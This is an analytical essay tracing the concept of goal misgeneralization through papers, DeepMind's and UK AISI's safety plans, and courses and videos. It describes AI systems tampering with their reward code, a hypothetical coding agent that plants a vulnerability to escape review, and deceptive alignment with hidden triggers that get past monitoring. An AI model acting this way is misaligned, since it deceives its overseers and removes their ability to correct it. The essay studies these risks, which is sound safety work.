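A system that ends a program before its tests run has interfered with how the system is scored. A more extreme form of this is reward tampering, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by Bengio and colleagues, treats as a kind of goal misgeneralization. People want the system to learn the goals they set, but it instead learns that it could get far more reward by taking control of the mechanism that supplies it.

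Bengio and colleagues compare such a system to a bear cub that does tricks for fish. Once grown, the bear realizes it can take the fish without doing the tricks. An AI system that understands computers might likewise notice that each of its past successes ended with a high number in a certain memory location. "Do what people ask" and "get a high number into that location" fit its training equally well, but they call for different actions once the system can write the number itself. Tampering then earns more reward at every step, whether or not the system does anything useful.

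So far this matches the delivery robot and its desks. But Bengio and colleagues also argue that tampering is the uniquely *correct* way for such a system to generalize, since under mild assumptions it yields the highest long-term reward. It is hard to see how the same behavior can be both correct generalization and misgeneralization, unless "reward" has two meanings:

| What counts as the reward | Score for tampering | Verdict |
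|---|---|---|
| The rule the designers had in mind, such as "the addressee takes the parcel" | 0 | Goal misgeneralization |
| The number the computer records | The maximum | Specification gaming, and optimal |

Under Langosco and colleagues' test, the answer depends entirely on this choice. Ngo and colleagues avoid the choice by putting goals about feedback mechanisms in a separate category. They note that tampering can earn high reward under any reward function, so a better reward function would not remove the incentive to tamper.

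Turner and Bengio disagree about whether a trained system would make this leap. Bengio and colleagues assume that a trained agent keeps trying to maximize the reward it expects. Turner argues that an agent trained to put trash away would leave the button alone, because pressing it would reinforce button-pressing and lead to a future with less trash put away. Bengio and colleagues cite weak forms of tampering by advanced models, but in scenarios that researchers had engineered to make tampering possible. Those cases show that models can tamper, but they are little evidence of whether a system that had never tampered in training would begin to do so because it had reasoned about how its reward works.

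The premise that a reward is correct also has a limit, because a sufficiently capable system could tamper with the reward. Turner points out in an appendix to his second essay that any reward has to come from some physical device, and a system able to alter the device can always make it produce a higher number. A penalty for tampering doesn't help if the system can later remove the penalty too. No physical reward is therefore correct in every situation such a system could bring about. The CoinRun reward counts as correct only because the agent can move, jump and touch things but cannot reach the code that counts its points.

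## The concept in the safety plans of laboratories and public bodies

Google DeepMind included goal misgeneralization in its thinking about catastrophic risk within a month of publishing its paper, and in 2025 it named it as one of two sources of misalignment. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems and researches how to make them safe, plans work on much the same problem but describes it in different terms.

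### One of two technical causes

In their announcement of the paper on 7 October 2022, Shah and colleagues wrote that they were already working on two of the remedies it suggests, interpretability and recursive evaluation.

The concept got a larger role on 1 November, in a forum post on threat models by Kenton, Shah and six colleagues. They had reviewed published accounts of how misaligned AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and they sorted these by technical cause and by the path from cause to catastrophe. The possible causes were specification gaming and goal misgeneralization. The paths were a system seeking power in ways its designers did not intend, and complicated interactions among many systems that people depend on and cannot easily stop. *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (Vika, 2022) collects the post with the team's related posts.

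To tell the causes apart, the authors judged whether feedback was correct using only the actual training data. Feedback is good if it rewards exactly the outputs that a competent, well-motivated AI would choose. By this test, the two delivery robots with identical training both failed through goal misgeneralization. One robot's reward function had a bug that rewarded visits to empty desks, but no desk was ever empty in training, so both robots received good feedback. The authors acknowledged the drawback that a single wrong reward among a huge number of training examples turns the failure into specification gaming, even if that example made no difference to what the system learned.

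Five of the accounts they reviewed involved both causes and a power-seeking system, as did the account the team found most plausible. The team had asked which account would be most likely if misaligned AI caused an existential catastrophe, so its answer doesn't show how likely such a catastrophe is. None of the reviewed accounts led from goal misgeneralization to catastrophe through the interaction of many systems. Shah and his coauthors had hinted in their paper at such a path, where the failures of a few systems change the world enough to make others fail.

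One commenter thought the team's account included steps that a disaster doesn't require. Training on human ratings already rewards answers that fool the raters, the commenter argued, so specification gaming could cause a disaster even if no system ever planned to seek power. A team member replied that extra detail is useful if it covers most of the probability and suggests a remedy. He or she guessed that catastrophe from misalignment was about 20 times as likely to involve explicit deception as not. Because a deceptive system must at some point compute a reason to deceive, researchers could look for that computation. DeepMind's later plan also aims to find out what a system "knows".

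### A wrong goal or a mistake

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its illustrative example is a system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Five of the people who wrote the 2022 threat-model post worked on the plan, as did Mikulik, who wrote *2-D Robustness*, and Turner, who had argued against dividing alignment into inner and outer problems.

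The plan covers misuse and misalignment, but not mistakes or the broader harms that arise when many people and systems interact. Misalignment means that an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. "Knowingly" has a very broad meaning here. The reason for the harmful output only has to lie in the system or its training and be one the designers would not endorse. Even a bias that the system cannot put into words counts. In a mistake, the harm depends on something the system had no information about. The plan's example is a joke about death told to a user who is at a funeral.

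The delivery robot's visit to the empty desk could be misalignment or a mistake. If its camera shows that nobody is there and it holds out the parcel anyway, the failure is misalignment, because it results from what the robot learned. If it has no camera, the failure looks more like a mistake. This distinction partly separates a wrong goal from a wrong belief, which neither of the 2022 definitions did. It also matters for the remedy, because greater capability should, according to the plan, reduce mistakes, but it can make a wrong goal more harmful.

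Misalignment in turn has two possible sources, specification gaming and goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues write in the plan that goal misgeneralization occurs if a system learns an unintended goal that fits the training data but leads to unwanted outputs in new situations. They cite both 2022 papers, but their definition is looser than either paper's because it doesn't require the system to stay competent in the new situation or to be capable of pursuing the intended goal.

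The new wording also shifts attention from what a system does to what it has learned. Under the 2022 definitions, the robot that plans its routes to desks has not yet failed while every addressee in the building is sitting at a desk. On the most natural reading of the plan, the robot's goal has already misgeneralized, because the plan treats misalignment as a property of the system and not of its surroundings. That brings the concept closer to inner misalignment in the 2019 sense and gives developers a reason to look for wrong goals before anything goes wrong.

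The two sources can also combine. The plan cites an experiment by Denison and colleagues (2024), who trained language models in environments that allowed minor specification gaming, such as telling users what they wanted to hear. The models occasionally went on to tamper with their own code to change their reward.

### The route to deception

The plan's greatest concern is deceptive alignment, in which a system pursues a long-term goal that it knows people don't want and deliberately disempowers them to achieve it. The plan lists three factors "required" for this: specification gaming, goal misgeneralization and improved capability, mainly the ability to plan while in use.

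The plan's example is a system that writes software and earns a reward each time programmers deploy one of its changes. It learns to get changes deployed rather than to write good code. At first it takes shortcuts where reviewers are unlikely to notice. Once it has more permissions and less oversight, it deploys a change that contains a vulnerability, which later lets it deploy code without review.

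This is a poor illustration of goal misgeneralization. According to the plan, both goals, good code and deployed changes, are consistent with the training information. But the reward counts deployed changes, so the system is pursuing exactly what it is rewarded for, and the result would count as specification gaming under Langosco and colleagues' score test. A clearer example would have reviewers who accepted only good code throughout training, so that the two goals led to different behavior only after the reviewers had gone.

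The combination does, however, fix a weakness in the argument of DeepMind's 2022 paper. There, the intended model and the deceptive model scored equally well in training, which left open why training would produce the deceptive one. In the plan, a deceptive model can score better than an aligned one by fooling the people who rate it, so a flawed reward favors it. Goal misgeneralization then explains how a goal learned on training tasks could extend to longer periods and new situations.

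But the October 2022 announcement had said that deceptive alignment could come from a correct reward alone, which is impossible if specification gaming is required. The two positions are compatible only if "required" refers to the route the plan describes.

The plan describes planning ability as very likely to arise and specification gaming as very common and hard to avoid. Its least certain estimate is for goal misgeneralization that leads to undesirable long-term goals, which it rates anywhere from very unlikely to plausible, depending on a model's inductive biases and the context in which people use the model. According to the plan, there were known examples of goal misgeneralization, but none had produced a long-term goal. The 2021 and 2022 experiments don't provide such an example, because their agents all pursued something within a single game or conversation, or chopped trees on a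 small board.

### Which safeguard is for which failure

DeepMind plans two lines of defense. Training should give the model the right goal, and if it doesn't, safeguards around the model should limit the harm.

The plan directly addresses specification gaming with amplified oversight, a family of methods for giving a system feedback as good as people could give if they understood all its reasons and had unlimited time to reflect. In debate, for example, two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge. A lawyer would need a very long time to check a contract of several thousand pages, but could quickly check a few lines that a second model has flagged as faulty.

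Better feedback of this kind corrects the scores only in cases that people examine, so it doesn't help with cases that never come up. In 2022, Shah's team listed recursive evaluation, including debate, among the remedies for goal misgeneralization, but the 2025 plan uses debate for a different purpose.

The plan has no equally direct statement about goal misgeneralization. The closest part is robust training, which is for models that behave well on the training distribution but badly outside it. The plan explains the need for robust training by describing rare failures caused by distribution shifts, and it cites the 2022 DeepMind paper there.

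In robust training, developers look for inputs on which the system does badly and then train it on them. They can alter existing inputs, have language models propose new ones, search for inputs that exploit known weaknesses, or choose those about which the system is most uncertain. This extends the remedy that worked in CoinRun, varying the coin's position during training. The CoinRun researchers knew to vary the coin's position, but developers of a general system would have to discover what to vary. According to the plan, it is also unclear whether such a search ever produces a robust system or only removes the kind of failure that is easiest to find.

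A deceptive system might make its failures impossible to find this way. For example, it might misbehave only after seeing the two prime factors of a number too large for anyone to factor. It could check the factors by multiplying them, but developers could never produce them for a training example. As a possible workaround, the plan mentions altering the network's internal activity to match the state it would be in after seeing the factors, then training it to behave well in that state. Developers would have to restrict which states they create, because some would correspond to believing that the developers want the bad action.

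People cannot check every action of a powerful system, so the plan relies heavily on cheaper AI judges to score behavior in training and monitor it afterwards. A judge is also a trained model, and its training may not prepare it for new situations. Because judges are not expected to generalize perfectly, the plan calls for them to recognize when they are uncertain and ask for more expensive oversight. This is hardest to ensure in the unfamiliar situations where a wrong goal is most likely to become apparent.

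When a judge raises an alarm in deployment, developers can investigate, replace the suspicious action with one from a more trusted system, or shut the system down. These responses don't depend on whether the cause was a bad reward or a misgeneralized goal.

| Part of the plan | Problem it addresses | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified oversight | Specification gaming | A debater can make a false argument whose flaw neither side is able to locate |
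| Robust training | Bad behavior outside the training distribution | Developers have to find the inputs on which the system fails |
| Monitoring | Misalignment from either source | Judges must be most reliable in unfamiliar situations |
| Access control and isolation | Misalignment from either source | The software that confines a system may have flaws it can exploit |
| Interpretability | Misalignment from either source | The research is not yet mature enough for uses such as detecting a model that only appears aligned |

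The authors add that developers should test a finished model with tools they did not use to train it. If bad behavior disappears when a model trains against a judge, the model may have become aligned, or may have learned to misbehave in ways the judge can't detect.

### A gap in the argument that a system is safe

Goal misgeneralization also appears in the plan as an obstacle to safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. A developer might argue that a model is too weak to cause severe harm, that supervisors would catch it in time, that its training gave it the intended goal, or that researchers understand it well enough to certify its outputs. Goal misgeneralization threatens the third argument. According to the plan, it is unclear how a developer could show that training had covered enough of the situations the system may meet, even if every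 reward was correct.

A rough calculation gives an idea of the difficulty. Say a wrong goal shows itself in 1 of every 10,000 situations, and a developer tests n situations drawn at random from those the system will face. The chance that all the tests miss it is

(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ.

If a failure occurs once in 10,000 requests, the chance of missing it is about 37% with 10,000 tests and about 5% with 30,000. A system that handles a million requests a day would show the failure about 100 times a day. These figures assume that the developer can test on the kinds of requests the system will receive in the future. In the story of the AI scheduler that kept booking restaurants during the pandemic, no number of tests drawn from 2019 would have included pandemic conditions.

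This argument depends more on the problem than on its name. The plan describes the obstacle as "goal misgeneralization or distribution shift", and a system that became incompetent in new situations would expose the same gap in coverage. Ordinary distribution shift could also justify robust training. The account of deceptive alignment depends more on the concept, because it requires a system that stays competent while pursuing the wrong goal.

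### Comparisons with other plans

DeepMind describes its plan as most similar to an approach that Anthropic discussed in 2023, but with significantly more emphasis on robust training, monitoring and security. These include the methods most relevant to goal misgeneralization. The comparison rests on DeepMind's reading of an older Anthropic document, and it concerns emphasis rather than vocabulary. Citing a 2022 document, DeepMind describes OpenAI's approach as focused on automating alignment research. Anthropic's 2025 study of models that cheated on programming tasks also examined how learned behavior generalizes, under the name "emergent misalignment".

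Outside the laboratories, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues, presents goal misspecification and goal misgeneralization as the two general ways in which reward maximization may produce misaligned agents. It defines goal misgeneralization as an AI learning a goal that appears correct during training but turns out to be wrong in deployment.

Bengio and colleagues attribute this to training on a limited amount of data, but more data might not solve the problem. DeepMind's replication of the CoinRun experiment made about a thousand times as many levels available as the original, and the agent still ran past the coin.

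### How the AI Security Institute describes the problem

UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda* does not use the term "goal misgeneralization". The British government released the agenda on 6 May 2025, according to the trade association techUK (2025). Much of it concerns risks such as cyberattacks, criminal misuse and manipulation. The section on alignment, where the institute's initial focus is on keeping AI systems honest, comes closest to discussing this failure.

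UK AISI warns there that a model may become dishonest because of the distribution shift between training and deployment. One response is online training, in which a model continues to learn while in use, but this works only on average, and any single output could still be dishonest. The delivery robot would visit some empty desks before learning from those mistakes. Such mistakes are acceptable when delivering parcels, but not in high-stakes settings, where AISI notes that even a single dishonest output could be dangerous. The agent in DeepMind's Tree Gridworld had nearly wiped out its forest before it learned to spare the last trees.

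The institute's alignment researchers organize their work around safety cases. *UK AISI's Alignment Team* describes their plan to sketch these arguments for promising methods and use the sketches to find gaps. The researchers particularly want proofs that a claim about a system will hold if its training has converged, meaning that further training would no longer change the result. Such a proof might show that a model is honest in all but a small share ε of cases.

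UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, part of the agenda for a research-funding program, the Alignment Project, covers how to keep a system's error rate in deployment at ε, its rate in training. The rate can rise when conditions change, as the desk-seeking robot's did, from 0.01 in training to nearly 1 in a building where people were rarely at their desks.

On the same page, the institute comes closest to describing goal misgeneralization. It asks when networks that appear aligned in training stop generalizing that alignment to new situations, "for example, by reverting to proxy goals". Like the 2022 papers, it explains that inductive biases determine which of the many functions that fit the training data a network learns.

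However, AISI's category is broader. Its other examples are leaking private information and producing deceptive outputs, and it doesn't require the system to remain competent or have any one goal. A chatbot that reveals a customer's address because of an unusual prompt would count, even if no goal explains why it did so.

The page turns this description into research questions:

- Are there critical periods of training in which a model learns most of its goal-like representations?
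- Which features of the data, the architecture and the training method promote harmful behavior in new situations?
- How much does a model's generalization depend on its random starting point?

Ramanauskas and Şimşek's experiments with many random seeds are relevant to the last question. Repeating them with a large language model would cost far more, which makes a theory that predicts the outcome more attractive.

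A companion page, UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, doesn't use the term either. It classifies deceptive alignment as a worst-case kind of out-of-distribution failure. It also uses two terms that readers of the 2022 papers could misunderstand. "Proxy objectives" appears in its definition of reward hacking and refers to the flawed targets that developers optimize, not to goals that a system learned by itself. "Under-specified" describes tasks with many correct answers, such as research advice. The worry is that a misaligned system could consistently choose correct answers that also cause harm, for instance by leaving openings for later attacks.

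On this page, UK AISI also considers how to tell whether a model's bad behavior comes from a wrong aim or a misunderstanding, which is a practical form of the question behind both definitions of goal misgeneralization. It asks whether researchers could strengthen ambiguous evidence by running many variations of the same case. To calibrate the method, they could try it on "model organisms", which are models deliberately made misaligned. Unlike with the CoinRun agent, they would then know the answer in advance.

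### The uses side by side

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) cites both the 2022 DeepMind paper and the 2025 plan.

| Document | Date | Term | Meaning given | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues, announcement of the paper | October 2022 | Goal misgeneralisation | Capabilities generalize, but the goal does not generalize as desired | Work on interpretability and recursive evaluation |
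| DeepMind threat-model post | November 2022 | Goal misgeneralization | Outside its training data, a system competently pursues an unintended goal | The team's account of how a catastrophe would most likely happen |
| *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* | February 2025 | Goal misgeneralization | A goal appears correct in training and turns out to be wrong in deployment | The case against agents that maximize reward |
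| Shah and colleagues, DeepMind's plan | April 2025 | Goal misgeneralization | A system learns an unintended goal that fits the training data but causes undesired outputs later | The account of deceptive alignment; less directly, robust training and monitoring |
| *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* | May 2025 | In the title of a cited work | – | A citation only |
| UK AISI, research agenda | May 2025 | "Distribution shift" | Dishonesty that arises between training and deployment | Online training |
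| UK AISI, learning theory | Undated | "Reverting to proxy goals" | Alignment in training fails to carry over to new situations | Research on training and inductive biases |
| UK AISI, reinforcement learning | Undated | "Out-of-distribution failure" | Deceptive alignment is the worst case | Experiments on deliberately misaligned models |

Shah, Krakovna, Varma and Kenton worked on DeepMind's 2022 paper, threat-model post and 2025 plan, which also share terminology.

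AISI probably knows DeepMind's vocabulary, though it uses different terms. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* directs researchers to lists of open problems from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety organization. Bengio, whose 2025 paper defines goal misgeneralization, sits on the project's advisory board, according to the UK government's announcement, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The reinforcement learning page also recommends a 2025 text by Pfau and Irving, and Pfau appears to be the researcher who helped modify the games for the first CoinRun experiments.

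These links make it likely that people at AISI knew the concept, but they don't show that it shaped the institute's priorities. The idea that training data leave a model's behavior undetermined is older than the name "goal misgeneralization", and D'Amour and colleagues had documented it in 2020 without referring to goals.

Similar caution applies to international documents. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) synthesizes scientific evidence for governments, so a definition there would not commit anyone to a safeguard. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets priorities and has separate sections on defining a system's purpose, building the system, and verifying that it works as specified. That arrangement resembles DeepMind's distinction between a flawed specification and a system that learns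 the wrong goal from a good one. But engineers separated specification from implementation long before research on goal misgeneralization began, so the resemblance is not evidence that the concept influenced the document.

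## Courses, videos and encyclopedias that explain the concept

jbkjr and Langosco (2021) announced the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in a forum post, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr is Koch's username). They hoped people would remember their examples, and wanted to convince machine learning researchers that the problem was real, much as an example from the boat-racing game CoastRunners had drawn attention to badly specified rewards.

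In CoastRunners, players get points for hitting targets along the course but none for finishing the race. According to Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025), the researchers who trained an agent on the game assumed that pursuing points would also lead it to finish the race, but it collected points without finishing. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, reached the end of the level without earning the reward.

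### Why CoinRun caught on

In a comment on the post, the researcher Neel Nanda praised the videos but said their online folder was hard to navigate. He thought the CoastRunners clip had done well because it was funny and easy to share. He suggested making a GIF or short YouTube video that showed the CoinRun agent for 5 to 10 seconds in training, then for 5 to 10 seconds in the test.

Both halves are necessary because someone who saw only the test might think the agent had never learned to play. The training clip shows that the agent could reach the coin, so the viewer can see that it kept its skills and still missed the reward.

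CoinRun also needs little explanation, because most people expect the player of a video game to collect coins. In the maze with color and shape, someone has to say whether the designers wanted yellow things or lines. The agent that collected too many keys may only have been inefficient. Shah commented that he especially liked CoinRun because it was clear that the agent's capabilities were robust and its objective was not. CoinRun is the only game that Langosco and colleagues name in their conference slides, and by 2023 Armstrong and colleagues were calling it "one of the key standard challenges in goal misgeneralisation".

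A short clip can't show how often the failure happens. Shah and colleagues describe the CoinRun videos on their website as cherry-picked. Viewers who had seen only a clip of an agent running past the coin probably wouldn't guess that Armstrong and colleagues' standard agent collected the coin in 59% of levels.

In DeepMind's public explanation of its 2022 paper, Shah and colleagues describe the redundant questions Gopher generated and the agent that followed its partner through colored spheres. They don't use CoinRun as an example. They had not designed the sphere-following agent to fail.

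### What the videos and courses teach

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, covered the CoinRun result in 2021 in "We Were Right! Real Inner Misalignment". According to the podcast episode *Education Advocacy for AI Safety w/ Rob Miles*, his channel has 145,000 subscribers and is the most popular video series on AI alignment. The video's title uses "inner misalignment", a term Koch and colleagues had avoided. "We were right" is fair if it means the failure can happen, as Hubinger and colleagues had predicted in 2019. But the experimenters set up the game to produce the failure, so the result doesn't confirm any prediction about how common it is.

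The YouTube channel Rational Animations uses human evolution, CoinRun and deceptive alignment to explain goal misgeneralization. Its script clearly separates the four combinations of good or bad capabilities with a right or wrong goal. It also corrects an exaggeration in the 2021 preprint by adding that accidents from incompetence can kill people.

However, its definition of "goal robustness" is wrong. According to the script, an agent has this property if it tries to pursue the same goal in different environments. The CoinRun agent meets that condition, since it went right in both training and the test, but in the test going right no longer led to the coin. In Mikulik's earlier version of the idea, robustness depended on whether the system still pursued what its designers wanted.

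The name "goal misgeneralization" and DeepMind's summary that a system's capabilities generalize "but its goal doesn't" can both mislead readers into thinking that the agent had the right goal and then switched to another. In the papers, the agent's behavior in training fits both goals, and the test shows which one it follows when they conflict.

Rational Animations describes inner misalignment as similar to goal misgeneralization, but more about the goals a system represents internally than about its behavior after a distribution shift. This is more careful than DeepMind's paper, which equates the two concepts.

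The script also adds a step to DeepMind's story about a deceptive model. Before the system has fully learned the intended goal, it becomes smart enough to realize that its designers will penalize it for misbehaving. It therefore behaves well until deployment, when knowing that training is over is enough of a distribution shift to change its behavior. Training might fail to correct the goal because the system already behaves well, so its trainers have nothing to penalize. The hypothesis is reasonable, but none of the experiments in the 2021 or 2022 papers tested it.

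BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, named Unit 3 of its alignment course after goal misgeneralization. The unit's main readings include DeepMind's post and paper, while the ICML paper is optional. A student who does only the main readings therefore learns DeepMind's broader definition, which also covers language models.

The service TYPE III AUDIO offers a recording of DeepMind's post as a reading for the AI Safety Fundamentals alignment course. In the post, DeepMind asks listeners to imagine being the blue agent in the world of colored spheres. This helps them see why following the partner looks like a good strategy during training. But it may also encourage them to think of the agent as having a point of view, which DeepMind's definition doesn't require.

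MIT's *Week 3*, a reading list for fellows in an AI safety program, places goal misgeneralization under inner alignment, alongside mesa-optimization and deceptive alignment. Its core readings are a different 2021 video by Miles, about mesa-optimizers, and three studies of language models. One of these, Anthropic's 2025 study of models that learned to cheat on programming tasks, started with a flawed reward, so the week covers more than the failure described in the 2022 papers. Both of those papers come last, under further readings.

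Vika and Shah (2025) announced Google DeepMind's own introduction, 75 minutes of short talks and exercises, in *A short course on AGI safety from the GDM Alignment team*. The first exercise in the *AGI safety course workbook* concerns a program that predicts the consequences of every possible plan, scores them, and carries out the plan with the highest score. People want a robot to push one box into a hole, but its metric gives a point for every box. The exercise teaches how a capable planner behaves when its metric differs from what people want. According to a slide, no machine learning is involved, so the robot has no learned goal that could misgeneralize.

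*What is goal misgeneralization?*, an online reference entry, takes part of its explanation almost word for word from the ICML paper. That passage correctly explains that several reward functions can fit the training data but call for different behavior outside it. But the entry also attributes the unexpected behavior to the system's "internal optimization process", though goal misgeneralization doesn't require one in either 2022 paper.

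| Explanation | Main examples | Term | Treatment of inner misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles, 2021 video on CoinRun | CoinRun | Inner misalignment | The title calls the result inner misalignment |
| Shah and colleagues, public explanation | Agent following its partner, Gopher | Goal misgeneralisation | Not mentioned |
| Rational Animations | Human evolution, CoinRun | Goal misgeneralization | Similar but distinct |
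| BlueDot Impact | Those in DeepMind's post and paper | Goal misgeneralisation | Main reading includes DeepMind's paper, which equates the two |
| MIT | Mostly language models | Goal misgeneralization | Goal misgeneralization is one kind of inner alignment failure |

### Four simplifications

People often say that the CoinRun agent "wants" to go right. That description predicts its behavior well, since the agent even ran through the permeable end wall. But the behavior doesn't establish what happens inside the network, because a network that merely reacts to each picture could behave the same way. Shah and colleagues state that their definition doesn't require a "desire" to pursue a goal.

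A second simplification is that the agent ignores the coin entirely. Rational Animations describes it as "completely ignoring the coin", and Koch and colleagues had already written in the 2021 preprint that it "generally ignores the coin completely". This is a good description of DeepMind's agents, which did almost as well when the coin was invisible. It is safer to say that the original team's agent mostly ignores the coin, because seeing the coin had some effect on how often it missed.

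The CoinRun experiment does not show mesa-optimization, in which a trained model runs a search of its own, though some explanations could give that impression. Langosco and colleagues pointed this out, and nobody on either team looked for a search inside the CoinRun network. The popular explainer *Mesa-Optimization* includes a useful caution that simple AI systems may not behave in complex enough ways to count as optimizers. A student who learns about mesa-optimizers from one video and sees CoinRun in another could easily miss that caution.

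Designers choose the training situations, the network and the learning method as well as the reward, and more varied training helped in both CoinRun and Monster Gridworld. The fourth simplification is to treat a correct reward as the designers' only tool, which would leave them helpless when it fails.

Koch and colleagues anticipated the objection that an agent can't reasonably be expected to choose the coin when the coin was always at the end of the level during training. They replied that this ambiguity is what makes the problem difficult. The agent isn't at fault, but the designer still has to provide the missing information without knowing which proxy the agent might learn.

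The Rational Animations script explains well how the researchers broke the link between going right and getting the coin by varying the coin's position, then points out that designers can do this only if they notice what is going wrong. However, it doesn't make clear that the team randomized the coin's position both in the test, which revealed the failure, and in some of the training levels, which made it rarer.

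### The analogy with human evolution

Langosco and colleagues trace public use of the evolution analogy in this context to at least 2016, when Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano wrote about related concerns. Hubinger and colleagues used it in 2019, and Koch and colleagues in 2021. Rational Animations opens its explanation with the analogy, and *Mesa-Optimization* also relies on it.

Evolution favors genes that help their carriers leave descendants, but people came to care about things that used to go along with having descendants, such as sex, food, love and friendship. Contraception lets people have sex without having children. Where rich food is plentiful, the appetite that once helped people survive can make them ill.

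Koch and colleagues used the analogy to argue that a complex environment contains many proxies and that a change of environment can stop a proxy from matching the objective. They compared the food example to their keys and chests experiment. Calories were worth seeking whenever possible while food was scarce, just as keys were when there were fewer keys than chests. Both habits became wasteful once food and keys were abundant.

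Rational Animations asks viewers to imagine an alien who watches life on Earth but can't read minds. In the Stone Age, the alien could not easily tell a creature that wants descendants from one that wants sex and sweet fruit. Once contraception was invented, the difference would be obvious. The example illustrates ambiguous training well, and it fits the papers' practice of attributing goals based on behavior.

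The main objection is that evolution and gradient descent work very differently. Evolution selects among genomes, and a genome does not directly set the strength of each connection in a brain. It has about 3 billion letters, while the brain has something like 100 trillion connections. The genome helps build a brain that learns from experience, whereas gradient descent directly adjusts the parameters that determine a network's behavior. The gap between genetic fitness and human desires may therefore come largely from this indirectness, in which case we can learn little from it about how far a trained network's goal will differ from its reward. Koch and colleagues acknowledged that evolution is "very different" from the gradient methods used to train networks.

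The objection weakens arguments that treat human history as evidence of how often AI systems will end up with the wrong goals. Rational Animations makes such an argument when it tells viewers that "this kind of stuff happens all the time with AI too". The objection doesn't affect the more limited point that selecting for one thing can produce a system that pursues another, which CoinRun shows without any appeal to biology.

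Evolution also had no intentions, so calling human desires a misgeneralized goal treats reproductive success as if somebody had wanted it. Evolution could not look ahead or add a missing situation to the training, whereas a company that expects department meetings can stage one before its delivery robot starts work.
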